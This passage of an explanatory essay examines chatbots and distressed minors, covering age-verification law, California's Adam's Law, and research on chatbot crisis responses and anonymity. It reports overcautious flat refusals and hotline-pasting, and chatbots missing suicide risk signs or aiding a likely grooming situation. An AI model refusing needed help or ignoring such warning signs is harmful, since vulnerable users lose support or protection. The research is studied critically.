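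*Paxton* may not extend to most chatbot conversations, because it concerned material that minors have no right to see. A discussion of depression or coming out is not obscene for a 15-year-old. In *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association* (2011), the Court struck down California's ban on selling violent video games to minors and refused to create a new category of speech that states could keep from children. If courts treat chatbots like video games, most age-check laws for chatbots would face strict scrutiny. *Paxton* may well cover sexual role-play, however.

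States can reply that they are regulating a product's design, not ideas. That argument seems plausible for a rule against disguising a machine as a person. It is harder to defend for New York's restriction on promoting suicide, because a court must look at what the chatbot wrote to apply the restriction.

### What lower courts have done since

Most rulings on age checks outside pornography concern social media and app stores, and they conflict. In December 2025, The Texas Tribune reported, a federal judge blocked a Texas law on app stores, comparing it to making every bookstore check each customer's age at the door. But in March 2026 the federal appeals court for California found that NetChoice had not shown it was likely to succeed in challenging a state requirement to estimate children's ages, according to Bloomberg Government's *NetChoice’s California Internet Law Win is Partly Reversed*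 (2026).

The Supreme Court has not settled the matter. It let Mississippi enforce a law requiring age checks on social media while a lawsuit continued, but Justice Brett Kavanaugh wrote that the law was probably unconstitutional, according to Bloomberg Government's *Supreme Court Allows Social Media Age Check Law for Now* (2025). Kavanaugh had joined the six-justice *Paxton* majority less than two months earlier, so he seems to doubt that its reasoning applies to social media.

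The Sixth Circuit's *NetChoice, LLC v. Yost* (2026) is the most encouraging of these decisions for supporters of parental consent. Two of three judges, writing separately, ruled for an Ohio law that requires a parent's consent before children under 16 can open social media accounts. Judge Eric Clay concluded that the law survived even strict scrutiny. Calvert (2026), in *Flawed Appellate Decision Upholding an Online Parental-Consent Mandate Merits Reversal*, objects that Clay accepted evidence of a potential connection between social media and harm, when *Brown* required a direct causal link. The same issue would arise with chatbots, because much of the public case against them rests on individual deaths.

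Clay and Judge Alice Batchelder also held that NetChoice could not assert minors' rights, because its members' commercial interests conflict with children's interests. If other courts agree, companies could struggle to defend their young users' anonymity in court, and frightened teenagers are unlikely to sue themselves.

Even a court ruling against age checks might not protect that teenager from a parent. In June 2026 a federal judge blocked Nebraska's age-verification and parental-consent rules for social media but left in place a dashboard that lets parents monitor a child's posts and messages, according to MediaPost's *Judge Blocks Social Media Law On First Amendment Grounds* (2026).

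Courts have also not settled whether a chatbot's replies are speech. In May 2025, the judge in Megan Garcia's case said she was "not prepared" to hold at that stage that they were. But she let Character.AI's maker assert its users' right to receive those replies, as Cheddar's *Judge rejects arguments that AI chatbots have free speech rights* reported. The settlement ended the case before an appeals court could rule on the question. Columbia Journalism Review's *Does AI have speech rights?* found in July 2026 that courts had given no definitive guidance. A widow suing OpenAI over a shooting at Florida State University disputes the company's First Amendment defence, according to Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*.

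States hoping to regulate chatbots may draw on an August 2026 ruling about social media feeds. *Judge won't block California's addictive-feeds law* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that a California judge refused to block limits on personalised feeds for minors, reasoning that such a feed mirrors the user's own interests and is not protected speech. The comparison is imperfect, because a feed ranks other people's posts while a chatbot writes new text. Civil-liberties lawyers fear what governments could do if that text had no protection, and one advocate quoted in Bloomberg Government's *AI Chatbot Suits Open New Frontier in Debate Over Online Speech* warned that a government could order chatbots to recognise only two genders. The argument from anonymous speech does not depend entirely on the legal status of the chatbot's replies, because the user's messages are still a person's own words.

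### The child nobody notices

The main objection to anonymous use is that it also hides children who need help. If a 13-year-old writes that she has taken an overdose, a service with no information about her can urge her to call an ambulance but cannot send one or ring her mother. If she survives and opens a new logged-out chat the next day, the service will not connect her with the earlier conversation. In RAND's survey, most young people who had asked a chatbot for help had told nobody about it, so perhaps no one else will notice that she needs help.

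Saubestre replies that safety requires privacy. A service can respond only to what a teenager tells it, and one who expects a report to her parents may write something milder or nothing. Her parents would then know no more than before, and she would have lost a place to talk. An anonymous service can still keep the conversation going, list crisis lines and ask whether she wants to give a phone number or address. She can identify herself when she decides the help is worth giving up her anonymity.

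This reply is fairly convincing for a 16-year-old who knows what she is hiding and from whom. It is much weaker for someone who has already decided to die, or for an 11-year-old who does not realise that the adult flattering her online is grooming her, because neither is likely to volunteer an address. Mullin would rather regulators enforced existing law against deceptive products and finished investigating how AI companies protect children. Those steps might make chatbots safer over time, but they would not help a service reach a child in immediate danger.

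## The case for protecting every user without asking who they are

A service that knows nothing about a child cannot reach her, but it still controls what its chatbot tells her. Supporters of protective defaults want companies to make conversations safe for every user, and to ask for personal information only when a protection won't work without it. For example, a chatbot can refuse to compare suicide methods without knowing whether the user is a 13-year-old or an adult.

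Protecting every user also works better when people lie about who they are. A 12-year-old who claims to be 21 may get past an age limit, but she still has the protections that apply to everyone.

### California's two ways to comply

California has come closest to writing this position into law. Its first statute on companion chatbots, SB 243, became law on 13 October 2025, according to CalMatters' *SB 243* (2025). The main duty does not depend on who the user is. Under the text the Legislature passed, a company may not run a companion chatbot unless it has a protocol for preventing content about suicide and self-harm. The protocol must include referring anyone who expresses suicidal thoughts to a crisis service.

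SB 243 gave companies a few extra duties toward users they knew to be minors, such as reminding them every three hours to take a break. Because these duties depended on knowing a user's age, companies had a reason not to check it, as they did under the federal law on children's data. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a stricter bill, AB 1064, which would have kept minors away from companions that could foreseeably encourage self-harm or sexual talk. Common Sense Media and OpenAI then proposed a ballot measure on chatbots, but dropped it after other child-safety groups objected to bypassing the legislature. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *Companion chatbots* (2026) describes the next bill, SB 1119, as building on that measure.

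Newsom signed SB 1119 on 10 September 2026 along with 12 other child-safety bills, as Xinhua's *California tightens child safety rules for social media, AI chatbots* (2026) reported. Its official name is Adam's Law, after Adam Raine. The text published by CalMatters (2026) requires companies either to determine each user's age or to give every user the protections meant for children. Most of those protections start on 1 July 2027.

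By default, a child's chatbot may not carry memories from one conversation into the next or send push notifications. It must stop after an hour of continuous use or two hours in a day. The company must also take reasonable measures to keep the chatbot from encouraging self-harm, drug use or disordered eating, and from expressing romantic interest, claiming to be conscious, or discouraging a child from confiding in a suitable adult.

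The law also requires a company to do at least one of two things if it determines that there is a credible and imminent threat of suicide or self-harm by a child. It can notify a parent whose account is linked to the child's, as long as this does not risk serious harm to the child, and tell the child that it is doing so. Or it can give the child a direct way to reach 988, the American crisis line, or an equivalent service. A button that calls 988 doesn't require a linked account, so it also works for users the company can't identify.

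The summary from the office of Senator Padilla, the bill's author, mentions a required notice to parents but not this alternative. An earlier draft gave parents a much larger role. The July analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection says that draft would have alerted a linked parent by default within 12 hours whenever a child's account showed a substantial risk of harm.

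A company has some identity-based duties whichever option it picks. If it knows of a child's death or serious self-harm connected with the conversations, it must notify a parent where practicable and keep the relevant chats for at least three years. This clause has no exception for a dangerous parent, although the clause on imminent threats does. California's limit on memory exempts information needed to keep the child safe, unlike New York's.

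Companies may be less able to avoid asking users' ages than it seems. Eichen and Leong (2026) explain in *Adam's Law*, an analysis for the law firm ZwillGen, that apps in California will have to request an age signal from the phone's operating system, and that receiving one counts as knowing the user's age range. Apps will therefore often learn a user's age range even if the company doesn't want to know it. Companies can avoid this more easily when people use a chatbot through a web browser.

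### Ways to build a safer chatbot

A company can offer separate versions for adults and under-18s. Character.AI introduced a separate model for teenagers in late 2024, then stopped offering teenagers open-ended chats a year later. Separate versions let each group have a suitable product, but a teenager who gives a false birth date gets the adult one, so the company needs a reliable age check for everyone.

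With strict defaults that adults can lift, everyone starts with a restricted version of the chatbot, and only adults who want fewer restrictions have to prove their age. OpenAI announced in September 2025 that ChatGPT would use its under-18 settings when it could not tell whether a user was an adult. A mistake then leaves an adult with a restricted chatbot, which is annoying but usually less serious than leaving a child with an unrestricted one.

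Restrictions alone won't help someone who is already suicidal. *From Risk Avoidance to User Empowerment in AI Mental Health Crisis Support* (Kaveladze, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026) argues that some companies make chatbots refuse, or paste in a hotline number, mainly to protect themselves from lawsuits. The paper proposes that chatbots imitate "community helpers", such as teachers and clergy, who are not clinicians but have learned to notice warning signs, listen, and connect people with help. Such a chatbot would ask directly about suicidal thoughts and keep talking while it looked for a next step the person could accept. It might help them write a safety plan or rehearse a call to a crisis line.

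A chatbot could do all of this without knowing the user's name. Kaveladze and colleagues do limit their proposal to adults and older adolescents, however, and want stricter safeguards for younger children. Several of them have worked for Microsoft, which sells a chatbot, and they suggest shielding developers who follow agreed guidelines from liability. Their point about refusals could still be right, but this interest is a reason to look for evidence from other sources.

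Another Californian bill, AB 1988, took nearly the opposite approach. The California Board of Behavioral Sciences' *Companion Chatbots* (2026) analysed a version in April that required a companion chatbot to pause after a user made two credible crisis statements within 72 hours, and to direct the user to 988. By Kaveladze and colleagues' reasoning, the pause would come at the worst possible moment. A supporter could answer that a chatbot should not keep trying to help on its own when someone has twice mentioned suicide. The service doesn't have to know the user's name or age to apply the rule, but the rule works only if the service can recognise a returning user.

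### How well chatbots respond to strangers in distress

Protecting everyone works only if companies can make chatbots respond well, and tests from 2026 suggest that many still don't. In *SAFE-Teen*, Mock, Chen and colleagues (2026) used a language model to play teenagers aged 13 to 17 in 32,555 conversations with 18 chatbots. Clinicians wrote the 106 underlying scenarios and helped develop 22 safety criteria, and another model graded the transcripts. Each scenario had several versions. For example, the teenager might accept an offer of help in one and decline it in another. A chatbot that failed a criterion in any version failed it for the whole scenario, so the headline failure rates are higher than the chance of failure in a single conversation.

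Without special instructions, the chatbots failed 43.3% of the time. The researchers then added a prompt telling the chatbots that the user was 13 to 17 and that they should put safety first, avoid emotional dependence and encourage outside support. The failure rate fell to 24.9% overall, from 54% to 15% on emotional dependence, and from 26% to 5% on romantic and sexual boundaries.

The prompt combined the user's age with safety instructions, and Mock and colleagues did not test the instructions without the age, so their results can't show how much the age contributed. A company could give most of those instructions for every user. One comparison suggests that knowing the age isn't essential. OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol failed 14.0% of the time without the prompt, well below the 24.9% overall rate for chatbots that had it.

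Telling chatbots the user's age did not reduce the most dangerous failures. Whether or not they were told, the chatbots failed to respond adequately to indirect signs of suicide risk in 52% of cases and to self-harm in close to 75%. Part of the problem was that chatbots could notice a danger and still not act on it. Among the nine chatbots that saved the reasoning they wrote before replying, 66% of replies failed when the reasoning missed the risk, 58% when it noticed the risk but did not plan every step the criteria called for, and 14% when it planned every step. A company can train a model to plan those steps without learning anything about its users.

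These conversations were simulations, and no teenagers checked whether the messages sounded real. Agreement between the marking and the clinicians was only moderate in the small sample of replies to which a criterion applied. The researchers also tested the chatbots through application programming interfaces (APIs), the connections that other companies use to build products on a model, and consumer versions may have extra safeguards.

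RAND researchers measured that difference in March 2026. In *Suicide-Related Responses From AI Chatbots Through Application Programming Interfaces and Consumer-Facing Apps*, Cantor, Huang and colleagues (2026) put 30 questions about suicide to five chatbots, 100 times each, through both the consumer websites and the APIs, and switched off memory and personalisation where they could. On questions that clinicians had rated as very high risk, the websites gave a direct answer 4.6% of the time and the APIs 24.8%. On questions one risk level lower, the figures were 48.4% and 80.1%.

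Companies seem able to add protections that work for users they know little about, but an app that another firm builds on the same model may not have them. A direct answer isn't always bad. For example, when a user reported suicidal thoughts and asked for advice, a reply telling them to call 988 counted as direct, while one that only declined to help counted as indirect.

People who work with vulnerable children dislike flat refusals. In *Beyond "I Can't Help with That"*, Cha, Shukla and colleagues (2026) interviewed 19 practitioners, including social workers and therapists, and showed them chatbots' replies to messages from fictional children in trouble. One practitioner said that a child who finally asks for support and gets none may learn never to ask again.

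The practitioners were also alarmed by what chatbots overlooked. In one scenario, a 14-year-old asked for gift ideas for a 33-year-old partner, and a chatbot supplied them without questioning the relationship. In another, a young person who had just failed a test asked where to find high bridges. Both messages contained the warning sign, so the chatbot did not need an account or identity document to notice it. The messages lacked other facts, such as whether it was safe to tell a parent, which a verified age would not reveal either. Many of the practitioners wanted chatbots to ask more questions before giving advice.

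One interviewee in Cha and colleagues' study suggested that a chatbot could avoid asking for a user's age by explaining what help is available at each age and letting the user find the part that applies. That would work well for questions about clinics or legal rights. The chatbot replies in the study came from models available in mid-2025 and each answered a single message, so the interviews are better evidence of what good help looks like than of how often current chatbots provide it.

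Safeguards are hardest to maintain in long conversations. OpenAI acknowledged in August 2025 that its own could become less reliable as a conversation grew, and Mock and colleagues cite newer research suggesting that models may get worse at detecting suicidal thoughts as a chat goes on. Without the prompt, failures on drug misuse and on diagnosing mental illness also each rose by about 12 percentage points when the simulated teenagers pushed back against a refusal. Those chats lasted at most 20 exchanges, while Adam Raine used ChatGPT for months.

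California's one-hour limit is a crude answer to this problem, but it works without identifying anyone. The two-hour daily limit is easier to evade, since a logged-out user could clear their cookies and start again.

### Whether chatbots help distressed people

If chatbots make distressed people worse, deterring those people from using them is no loss. Age checks would then have fewer drawbacks, and defenders of anonymous use would be protecting access to something harmful. Controlled trials offer some evidence on whether chatbots help or harm, mostly for adults with mild or moderate problems.

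The results are best for depression. *The effectiveness of AI-based cognitive behavioral therapy chatbots for anxiety and depression*, a meta-analysis from November 2026, pooled trials of chatbots that teach people to change unhelpful thoughts and habits. Compared with control groups, the chatbots reduced depression symptoms by 0.40 standard deviations across ten studies with 1,301 participants, which researchers usually call a small to medium effect. Across eight studies with 1,161 participants, the chatbots had no significant effect on anxiety.

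Most people who confide in a chatbot use a general one, and there is much less evidence about those. Kuta, Novak and colleagues (2026), in *Effectiveness of a Fully Automated Mobile Therapeutic Versus a General Chatbot*, randomly assigned 147 adults to a therapy chatbot, ordinary ChatGPT or no intervention for three weeks. Relative to the control group, depression scores on one common questionnaire fell by similar amounts in both chatbot groups, 0.47 standard deviations with the therapy chatbot and 0.44 with ChatGPT. Scores for anxiety, well-being and a second depression scale did not change significantly. The study was a small pilot and excluded anyone in psychiatric treatment.

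*Can AI Help You Get Over Your Breakup?* (Menzel and Schimpf, 2026) reports a larger benefit from a narrower trial of 254 adults who had been through a breakup. Some had a single session with a chatbot designed to help them reconsider their beliefs about the breakup, while the others only completed a survey. A week later, distress had fallen more in the chatbot group, by 0.70 standard deviations among those who finished, and a smaller advantage seemed to remain after a month. The control group knew they had received no treatment, which may have inflated the difference.

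Specialised chatbots may do better than general ones. *Exploring the Effectiveness of a Psychological Counseling Domain-Specific Chatbot (Nancy)* (Zhu, Gu and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial in which a counselling chatbot reduced depression and anxiety more than ChatGPT did over 28 days. Kuta and colleagues found no such advantage, though their trial was probably too small to detect a modest one.

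In another trial, distressed university students had lower anxiety after 12 weeks with an AI platform than after group therapy, according to ReachMD's *Conversational AI Agent Eases Psychiatric Symptoms In Randomized Trial* (2026). But Psychiatric News' *Conversational AI May Help Reduce Anxiety in Young Adults* notes that the benefit did not extend to symptoms of post-traumatic stress, and that the investigators saw the platform as an addition to existing care or an early step. The trial is therefore weak evidence that a chatbot would help someone who turns to it because of abuse.

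In the trial most relevant to everyday companionship, four weeks of talking to an AI model brought no discernible improvement in psychosocial health. Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, assigned 2,028 British adults to talk to the model for five to ten minutes every weekday, while another 1,506 people had only one conversation. The researchers adjusted the model's internal workings to make some versions warm and eager for a relationship and others cold and formal. People who talked to the warmer versions were about 6 points sadder on a 100-point scale when conversations ended. Participants assigned to emotional topics relied on the AI more than those discussing politics, but found it less helpful.

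Kirk and colleagues recruited a cross-section of the public, so their result doesn't contradict the trials in which depressed people improved. It does suggest that a company can protect users without identifying them, by making its chatbot encourage relationships less, whoever the user is. Giving the model access to users' earlier chats made no difference to how engaging or helpful they found it, so a company might lose little by switching memory off.

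These trials offer little guidance about someone in immediate danger. None was large enough to detect an effect on suicide, and researchers check on participants during a study. *First Therapy Chatbot Trial Yields Mental Health Benefits* (Dartmouth, 2025) described promising results for a therapy chatbot called Therabot but concluded that such tools critically need clinicians' oversight, which an anonymous user of a general chatbot does not have.

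An adult with mild depression would probably lose a modest but real benefit without access to a chatbot, but nobody knows whether chatbots help or harm suicidal 15-year-olds on average. This uncertainty is a reason to improve chatbots before deciding whom to keep from using them, because a better chatbot would help users whether or not they identify themselves.

### Treating adults as children

Universal limits can make a chatbot less useful to adults. Someone who uses heroin may need a blunt answer about which drugs could stop their breathing if combined with it, and a woman caring for her dying mother may want to talk for more than two hours in a night. In *Butler v. Michigan* (1957), the Supreme Court struck down a state ban on selling anyone a book that might corrupt minors, because it left adults to read "only what is fit for children". California avoids imposing such a rule outright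 by letting companies determine users' ages instead, but adults who refuse to prove their age may still get the children's version.

Under Adam's Law, a company that chose to protect everyone would have to take reasonable measures to stop its chatbot from trying to diagnose or treat any user, unless the chatbot was a regulated medical device. Adults without health insurance could lose the most, because they turn to AI for such advice more often. The law lets a company relax the limits on time, memory and notifications for a user it actually knows to be an adult, but it is unclear whether the company could also drop the other restrictions for that user.

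Supporters can reply that most of the limits take nothing of value from adults. Few people benefit from a chatbot that claims to be conscious or discourages them from seeing a doctor. A ban on encouraging drug use still allows honest warnings about overdoses, and Adam's Law expressly permits age-appropriate information about abuse, neglect and bullying. If an adult wants something that is unsuitable for children, such as sexual role-play, the company can ask whether they are over 18 and nothing more.

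This reply is convincing for role-play but much less so for drugs or abuse. The people who most need frank answers on those subjects may be the least willing to prove anything about themselves, so the answers they get depend heavily on how companies interpret the default. The penalties encourage caution. California can fine a company up to $5,000 per affected child for a negligent violation and $15,000 for an intentional one, but Adam's Law sets no penalty for giving an adult a uselessly vague answer about an overdose. The liability shield that Kaveladze and colleagues propose would ease that pressure, though it could make it harder for a family like the Raines to sue.

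## Does being identifiable stop people from seeking help?

Defenders of anonymous use assume that some people would go without help rather than prove who they are, and supporters of protective defaults partly rely on the same assumption. Researchers have tested parts of this assumption for decades, mostly on soldiers, patients and schoolchildren, and only recently on chatbot users. Fear of exposure keeps some people quiet, but it is much less clear how many of them a chatbot would lose by asking for identification, because most of the experiments varied something other than an identification requirement.

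### Why people might open up to a chatbot

A man who drinks a bottle of vodka a day might find it easier to tell a chatbot than his family doctor, for at least three reasons. The chatbot is a machine, so nobody will look shocked. It usually works without his legal name, so a leaked conversation would be harder to trace to him. He may also trust the company not to tell his wife, his employer or the police.

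Even researchers sometimes conflate being anonymous with talking to a machine. Gale Lucas, the psychologist who led an experiment with a computerised interviewer, contrasted what people will admit "in person versus anonymously" in a USC Today report on the work. Yet two strangers talking on a train can be anonymous to each other, and a patient who logs in to her hospital's chatbot is identifiable even though she is talking to a machine.

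Each safeguard affects only some of these conditions. A passport check reveals the user's name but leaves them talking to a machine. With a parental alert, a teenager can no longer be confident that nobody will find out. If employees review worrying chats, the user has a human audience again. Evidence that people open up to machines is therefore only weak evidence that a passport check would stop them from doing so.

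### Talking to a machine

*It's Only a Computer*, a 2014 experiment by Gratch, Lucas and colleagues, isolated the effect of a human audience. An animated character on a screen interviewed adults about their lives and symptoms. The researchers told some participants, chosen at random, that artificial intelligence ran the character. They told the others that a colleague in another room was operating it and could see and hear them. In both groups, a person operated the character in some sessions and software did in the rest. The researchers recruited 239 people and analysed 154, mainly because they excluded participants who didn't believe what they were told and sessions in which the operator found out what the participant had been told.

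Participants who believed a computer controlled the character scored 16.5 on a scale of fear of being judged, compared with 18.6 for those who believed someone was watching. They also tried slightly less hard to make a good impression. Who actually controlled the character made no difference to either score. The paper gives the difference in fear as 0.75 standard deviations, but the test statistic it reports implies about half that, a modest effect.

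Both groups were told that the system would preserve their anonymity, so the experiment shows how an audience affects people who already feel anonymous. It measured how they felt, not what they revealed. *Reporting Mental Health Symptoms* (Lucas, Rizzo and colleagues, 2017) says a journal article on the same work found that participants who believed they were talking to a computer also disclosed more personal details.

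Survey researchers have found much larger effects among teenagers. In a 1998 study in *Science*, Charles Turner and colleagues randomly assigned about 1,700 American boys aged 15 to 19 to answer sensitive questions either on paper or on a laptop that read the questions aloud through headphones. Of the boys who used the laptop, 5.5% reported sexual contact with another male, compared with 1.5% of those who used paper. Reports of injecting drugs were also at least three times as common in the laptop group.

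The interviewers had come to the boys' homes, so the survey team knew their addresses in either case. The laptop mainly reduced the chance that an interviewer or a parent would see an answer. Turner's result, often taken as support for anonymity, also shows that people will admit a good deal to an organisation that could identify them, provided nobody nearby can see their answers.

A more recent experiment found no such benefit. In *Can Medical Chatbots Trigger Disinhibition and Encourage Health Information Disclosure?* (2026), Alsaad, Alanezi and colleagues asked 373 adults to imagine a mental health consultation. Everyone read the same exchange, which ended with the question "Do you ever see or hear things that others don't?" The question came from a doctor in the room, a doctor typing through a computer, or a chatbot called MindGuideBot.

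Participants felt no less inhibited with the chatbot than with either doctor. They were also less willing to tell it private information, rating their willingness at 3.85 on average, compared with 4.23 for the doctor who typed and 4.78 for the doctor in the room. Alsaad and colleagues conclude that when the stakes are high, people's distrust of the machine outweighs their relief at not being judged.

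Their data support a narrower conclusion, that people clearly preferred meeting in person to using a screen. The gap between the chatbot and the typing doctor was not statistically significant. Many of the people assigned to the typing doctor also seem to have thought they were dealing with a machine. On a seven-point scale, their average agreement that they had chatted with one was 5.12, compared with 5.92 in the chatbot group. Comparing these two groups therefore did little to isolate the effect of talking to a machine. The study also involved nobody with a real secret at stake.

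The findings of the two interview experiments are compatible. Someone may worry less about being judged when talking to a machine and still prefer to tell a doctor about hearing voices, because a doctor can prescribe treatment. People who have found therapy difficult may prefer the chatbot. Kuhlmeier, Bauch and colleagues (2025), in *Designing Chatbots to Treat Depression in Youth*, interviewed 14 German teenagers with current or past depression, and 12 said they would be less anxious about using a chatbot than about seeing a human therapist. But the study excluded teenagers with suicidal thoughts, and nine of the 14 were already in therapy.

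### Withholding a name

The most frequently cited evidence on the effect of giving one's name comes from the US Army. Soldiers returning from a war zone complete a health questionnaire that goes on their military record. Lieutenant Colonel Christopher Warner and colleagues also gave an anonymous version to soldiers from one infantry brigade. Fox News' *Mental health tests don't catch all troubled troops* reported that those who answered anonymously were two to four times as likely to report mental health problems and to want help. Among soldiers who screened positive for depression or post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD), about one in five said they had been uncomfortable answering the official form honestly.

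Lucas and colleagues point out that Warner's team compared the average for the 1,712 soldiers who volunteered for the anonymous survey with the average for all 3,502 who filled in the official form, rather than comparing each soldier's two sets of answers. Troubled soldiers may have been more likely to volunteer, which would have raised the rate in the anonymous survey. But nearly half the brigade took part, so even if every troubled soldier had volunteered and anonymity had changed nobody's answers, the rate among volunteers would have been only about twice the overall rate. Self-selection could therefore explain a twofold difference but not a fourfold one.

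The harder problem in applying the study to chatbots is that the official form went to the soldiers' employer. Warner told Fox News that soldiers worried about their careers and what others would think of them. They had reason to fear losing a posting or a security clearance, so the study measured the effect of giving their names to an organisation that could use their answers against them. Most people who ask a chatbot about depression face no comparable threat from the company. But an undocumented immigrant or a mother in a custody dispute might think they do, and the soldiers are a fairly good comparison for them.

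The effect also seems to depend on the condition. Members of the British armed forces reported PTSD more often on an anonymous questionnaire than on an identifiable one, but they reported common mental disorders, such as depression and anxiety, no more often.

Lucas and colleagues asked 24 members of the Colorado National Guard, just back from a year in Afghanistan, about three symptoms of PTSD, questioning each soldier in three ways. The soldiers reported an average of 0.25 symptoms on the official form and 0.33 on an anonymised copy, a difference that could easily be due to chance. They reported 0.79 to an animated interviewer that nodded, expressed sympathy and asked follow-up questions.

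Removing the name appeared to make almost no difference and a sympathetic manner a large one, but 24 people are too few to rule out a sizeable effect of anonymity. The "anonymised" copy also carried a participant number, and the soldiers had signed releases letting the researchers see their official forms, so a wary soldier could easily have assumed that someone would link the two. In a second study, 126 current and former service members reported an average of 1.21 symptoms to the interviewer and 1.05 on the anonymised form, a smaller gap than in the first study and not quite statistically significant. The gap remained clear among those with milder symptoms.

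The army could not follow up an anonymous form with an offer of treatment. Psychiatric News' *Soldiers Refrain From Revealing MH Problems* describes earlier work by Warner in which more soldiers engaged in care when a professional saw them immediately after the screening than when they were referred to a later appointment elsewhere. Seeing soldiers immediately requires knowing which soldier gave which answers.

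In late 1986, Oregon began letting visitors to public clinics choose an anonymous HIV test instead of a confidential one. Laura Fehrs and colleagues reported in *The Lancet* in 1988 that demand for testing rose by about half, and more than doubled among gay and bisexual men. Publicity about AIDS was also growing at the time, so anonymity may not account for the whole increase.

When six states later began requiring the names of people who tested positive, Allyn Nakashima and colleagues (1998) found no significant fall in testing at publicly funded sites. Perhaps the rule deterred few people, or perhaps many didn't know about it. The Oregon clinics may be a better guide to chatbots, because people there made an explicit choice, and a chatbot user would almost certainly notice a request for a passport.

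People seem slightly less comfortable telling a chatbot who they are than telling it sensitive information. *Chatbot-assisted self-assessment (CASA)* (Nadarzynski, Knights and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 1,287 British adults from varied ethnic backgrounds about a chatbot for sexual health. On a scale from 1 (very comfortable) to 5 (very uncomfortable), they rated giving sensitive health information at 2.26, details that could identify them at 2.56, and basic facts such as ethnicity at 1.66. One interviewee was reluctant to give an email address because it would link all the other information together.

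The gap between 2.26 and 2.56 is small, and both figures are on the comfortable side of the scale. If those answers predict behaviour, a request for identifying details would deter a minority of users. A request for age alone might deter even fewer, but none of these studies tested an age check that didn't ask for the user's name.

Perceived anonymity can also matter to people a service already knows. For *A qualitative study assessing the acceptability of a multi-agent AI Chatbot*, Humphries, Msimango and colleagues (2026) interviewed 44 men who have sex with men and transgender women in South Africa after they had tried a counselling chatbot. Participants valued its privacy and anonymity, though some worried about their data. All were clients of the clinic that hosted the study, and they used the chatbot on a laptop provided by the researchers, with a member of staff on hand. They may have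 been describing relief at not facing a counsellor more than any real lack of a record.

### Trusting that nobody will find out

A patient can give a doctor her full name and still speak freely if she trusts the doctor to keep what she says private. Teenagers often most want to keep health information from their parents. *Confidentiality in health care*, a 1993 survey of 1,295 American high school students, found that 58% had health concerns they wanted to keep from their parents. A quarter said that in some situations they would go without care if their parents might find out. Among students with a regular source of care, 86% would see their usual doctor about a physical illness, but only 57% would go there with private questions about pregnancy, AIDS or drugs.

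*Influence of physician confidentiality assurances on adolescents' willingness to disclose information* (1997) reports a randomised trial in which 562 students at three Californian high schools listened to a recording of a medical appointment. The doctor promised complete confidentiality in one version, promised it with exceptions in another, and did not mention it in the third. The participants made up 92% of the students in classes that everyone had to take, so the results don't come only from teenagers who are keen to take part in research.

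Hearing a doctor promise confidentiality, with or without exceptions, raised the share of students willing to discuss sex, drugs or mental health from 39% to about 47%. The promises had a larger effect on whether students would return to that doctor. 53% said they would after hearing no promise, 62% after a promise with exceptions, and 72% after an unconditional one.

A doctor who admitted that confidentiality had limits therefore kept roughly half the benefit of promising complete secrecy. This is probably the most useful result for designing a chatbot that may alert someone. It suggests that a service that clearly says something like "I will contact your aunt if I think your life is in danger" would lose some teenagers' trust but could still be trusted more than one that says nothing about privacy. However, the students were imagining themselves as patients, and the trial is nearly 30 years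 old. Teenagers might also find a company's promise less believable than a doctor's, and duty-to-warn laws can limit what either may promise.

The trial also weakens the case that giving a name is the main problem. The imagined patients were all equally anonymous, but a few sentences about who else would find out still changed the answers. A parental alert could have a similar effect on a user who had never typed her name.

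### What chatbot users want

Teenagers tend to favour anonymity when asked directly about chatbots. In *Adolescent Perceptions of an Online Safety Chatbot*, Charles, Sauer and colleagues (2026) had 224 students at one Australian school try two simple chatbots that gave advice on problems such as cyberbullying and sexual blackmail. Asked whether such a service should be strictly anonymous, 69% said yes, 10% said no and the rest were unsure.

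The students were playing characters from short stories, in a classroom with a member of staff present. They gave up nothing by saying yes, and Charles and colleagues did not ask whether they would refuse to use a chatbot that knew who they were. Students who said yes might still have used one. Students who reported clicking on a link to a support service had trusted the chatbot more than those who did not. Anonymity might raise that trust, but the study did not vary whether students were anonymous.

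The best recent evidence on suicidal thoughts is thin. In *Seeking Help from Chatbots for Suicide Thoughts*, Heo, McBride and colleagues (2026) asked 58 people with clinically significant depression or anxiety where they would turn if they were thinking of suicide. On average, they were less likely to choose a chatbot than friends and family or professionals. Those more inclined to use a chatbot were also more inclined to use anonymous online sources, but no more or less inclined to use friends and family or professionals as a group. Once the researchers adjusted for people's general readiness to seek help, those with a stronger intention to use a chatbot had a weaker intention to turn to friends.

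The link with anonymous sources could mean that suicidal people choose chatbots for their anonymity, but it could equally mean that some people are comfortable using the internet. Nobody in the study had to choose between an anonymous chatbot and one that had their name, and 58 people are too few to measure such links precisely. The answers also can't show what anyone would do in a crisis. They do raise the possibility that chatbots sometimes take the place of friends. If so, a person turned away by an identity check might not tell anybody. Some young people in RAND's survey had confided in a chatbot and no one else.

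*The Impact of Security and Privacy Controls on Users' Emotional Engagement* (Kwesi, Cao and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to testing identification itself. It surveyed 354 American adults who used chatbots for emotional support at least monthly. Each participant read descriptions of four of nine privacy features and rated how much having each one would change their willingness to use a chatbot.

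The option to delete conversations was among the most popular features. "Anonymous chat", which here meant keeping a conversation out of the account's history, was about as popular. Using the chatbot without logging in was less popular, and its odds of a higher rating were less than half those of deletion. This compares login-free use with a more popular feature, not with a compulsory login, so it does not mean that login-free use put people off.

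The written answers explain the lukewarm response. About a third of participants (121) thought an account would keep their chats private from people who pick up their phone, such as a "snoopy spouse". Almost as many (110) felt safer if nothing linked them to the conversation. One said extra login steps would let someone tie the chats to them legally. Another worried that being too honest about mental health could bring the police to their door.

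Requiring everyone to open an account would reassure the first group and alarm the second, and an average could hide both reactions. Kwesi and colleagues also left out people who don't use chatbots for support, so their sample could not include anyone who already stays away because of privacy. The wary group might be larger among those non-users. A further 59 participants did not believe any of the controls would really protect them, so a company that built a genuinely anonymous service might struggle to convince the people it was meant for.

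Identification can also deter people because it takes effort. Participants considered an extra login step, such as a code sent by text message, about as protective as deletion, but it did much less to increase their willingness to use the chatbot. One participant said that logging in takes more energy when you are depressed. A face scan could deter such a user even if they didn't mind the company seeing their face.

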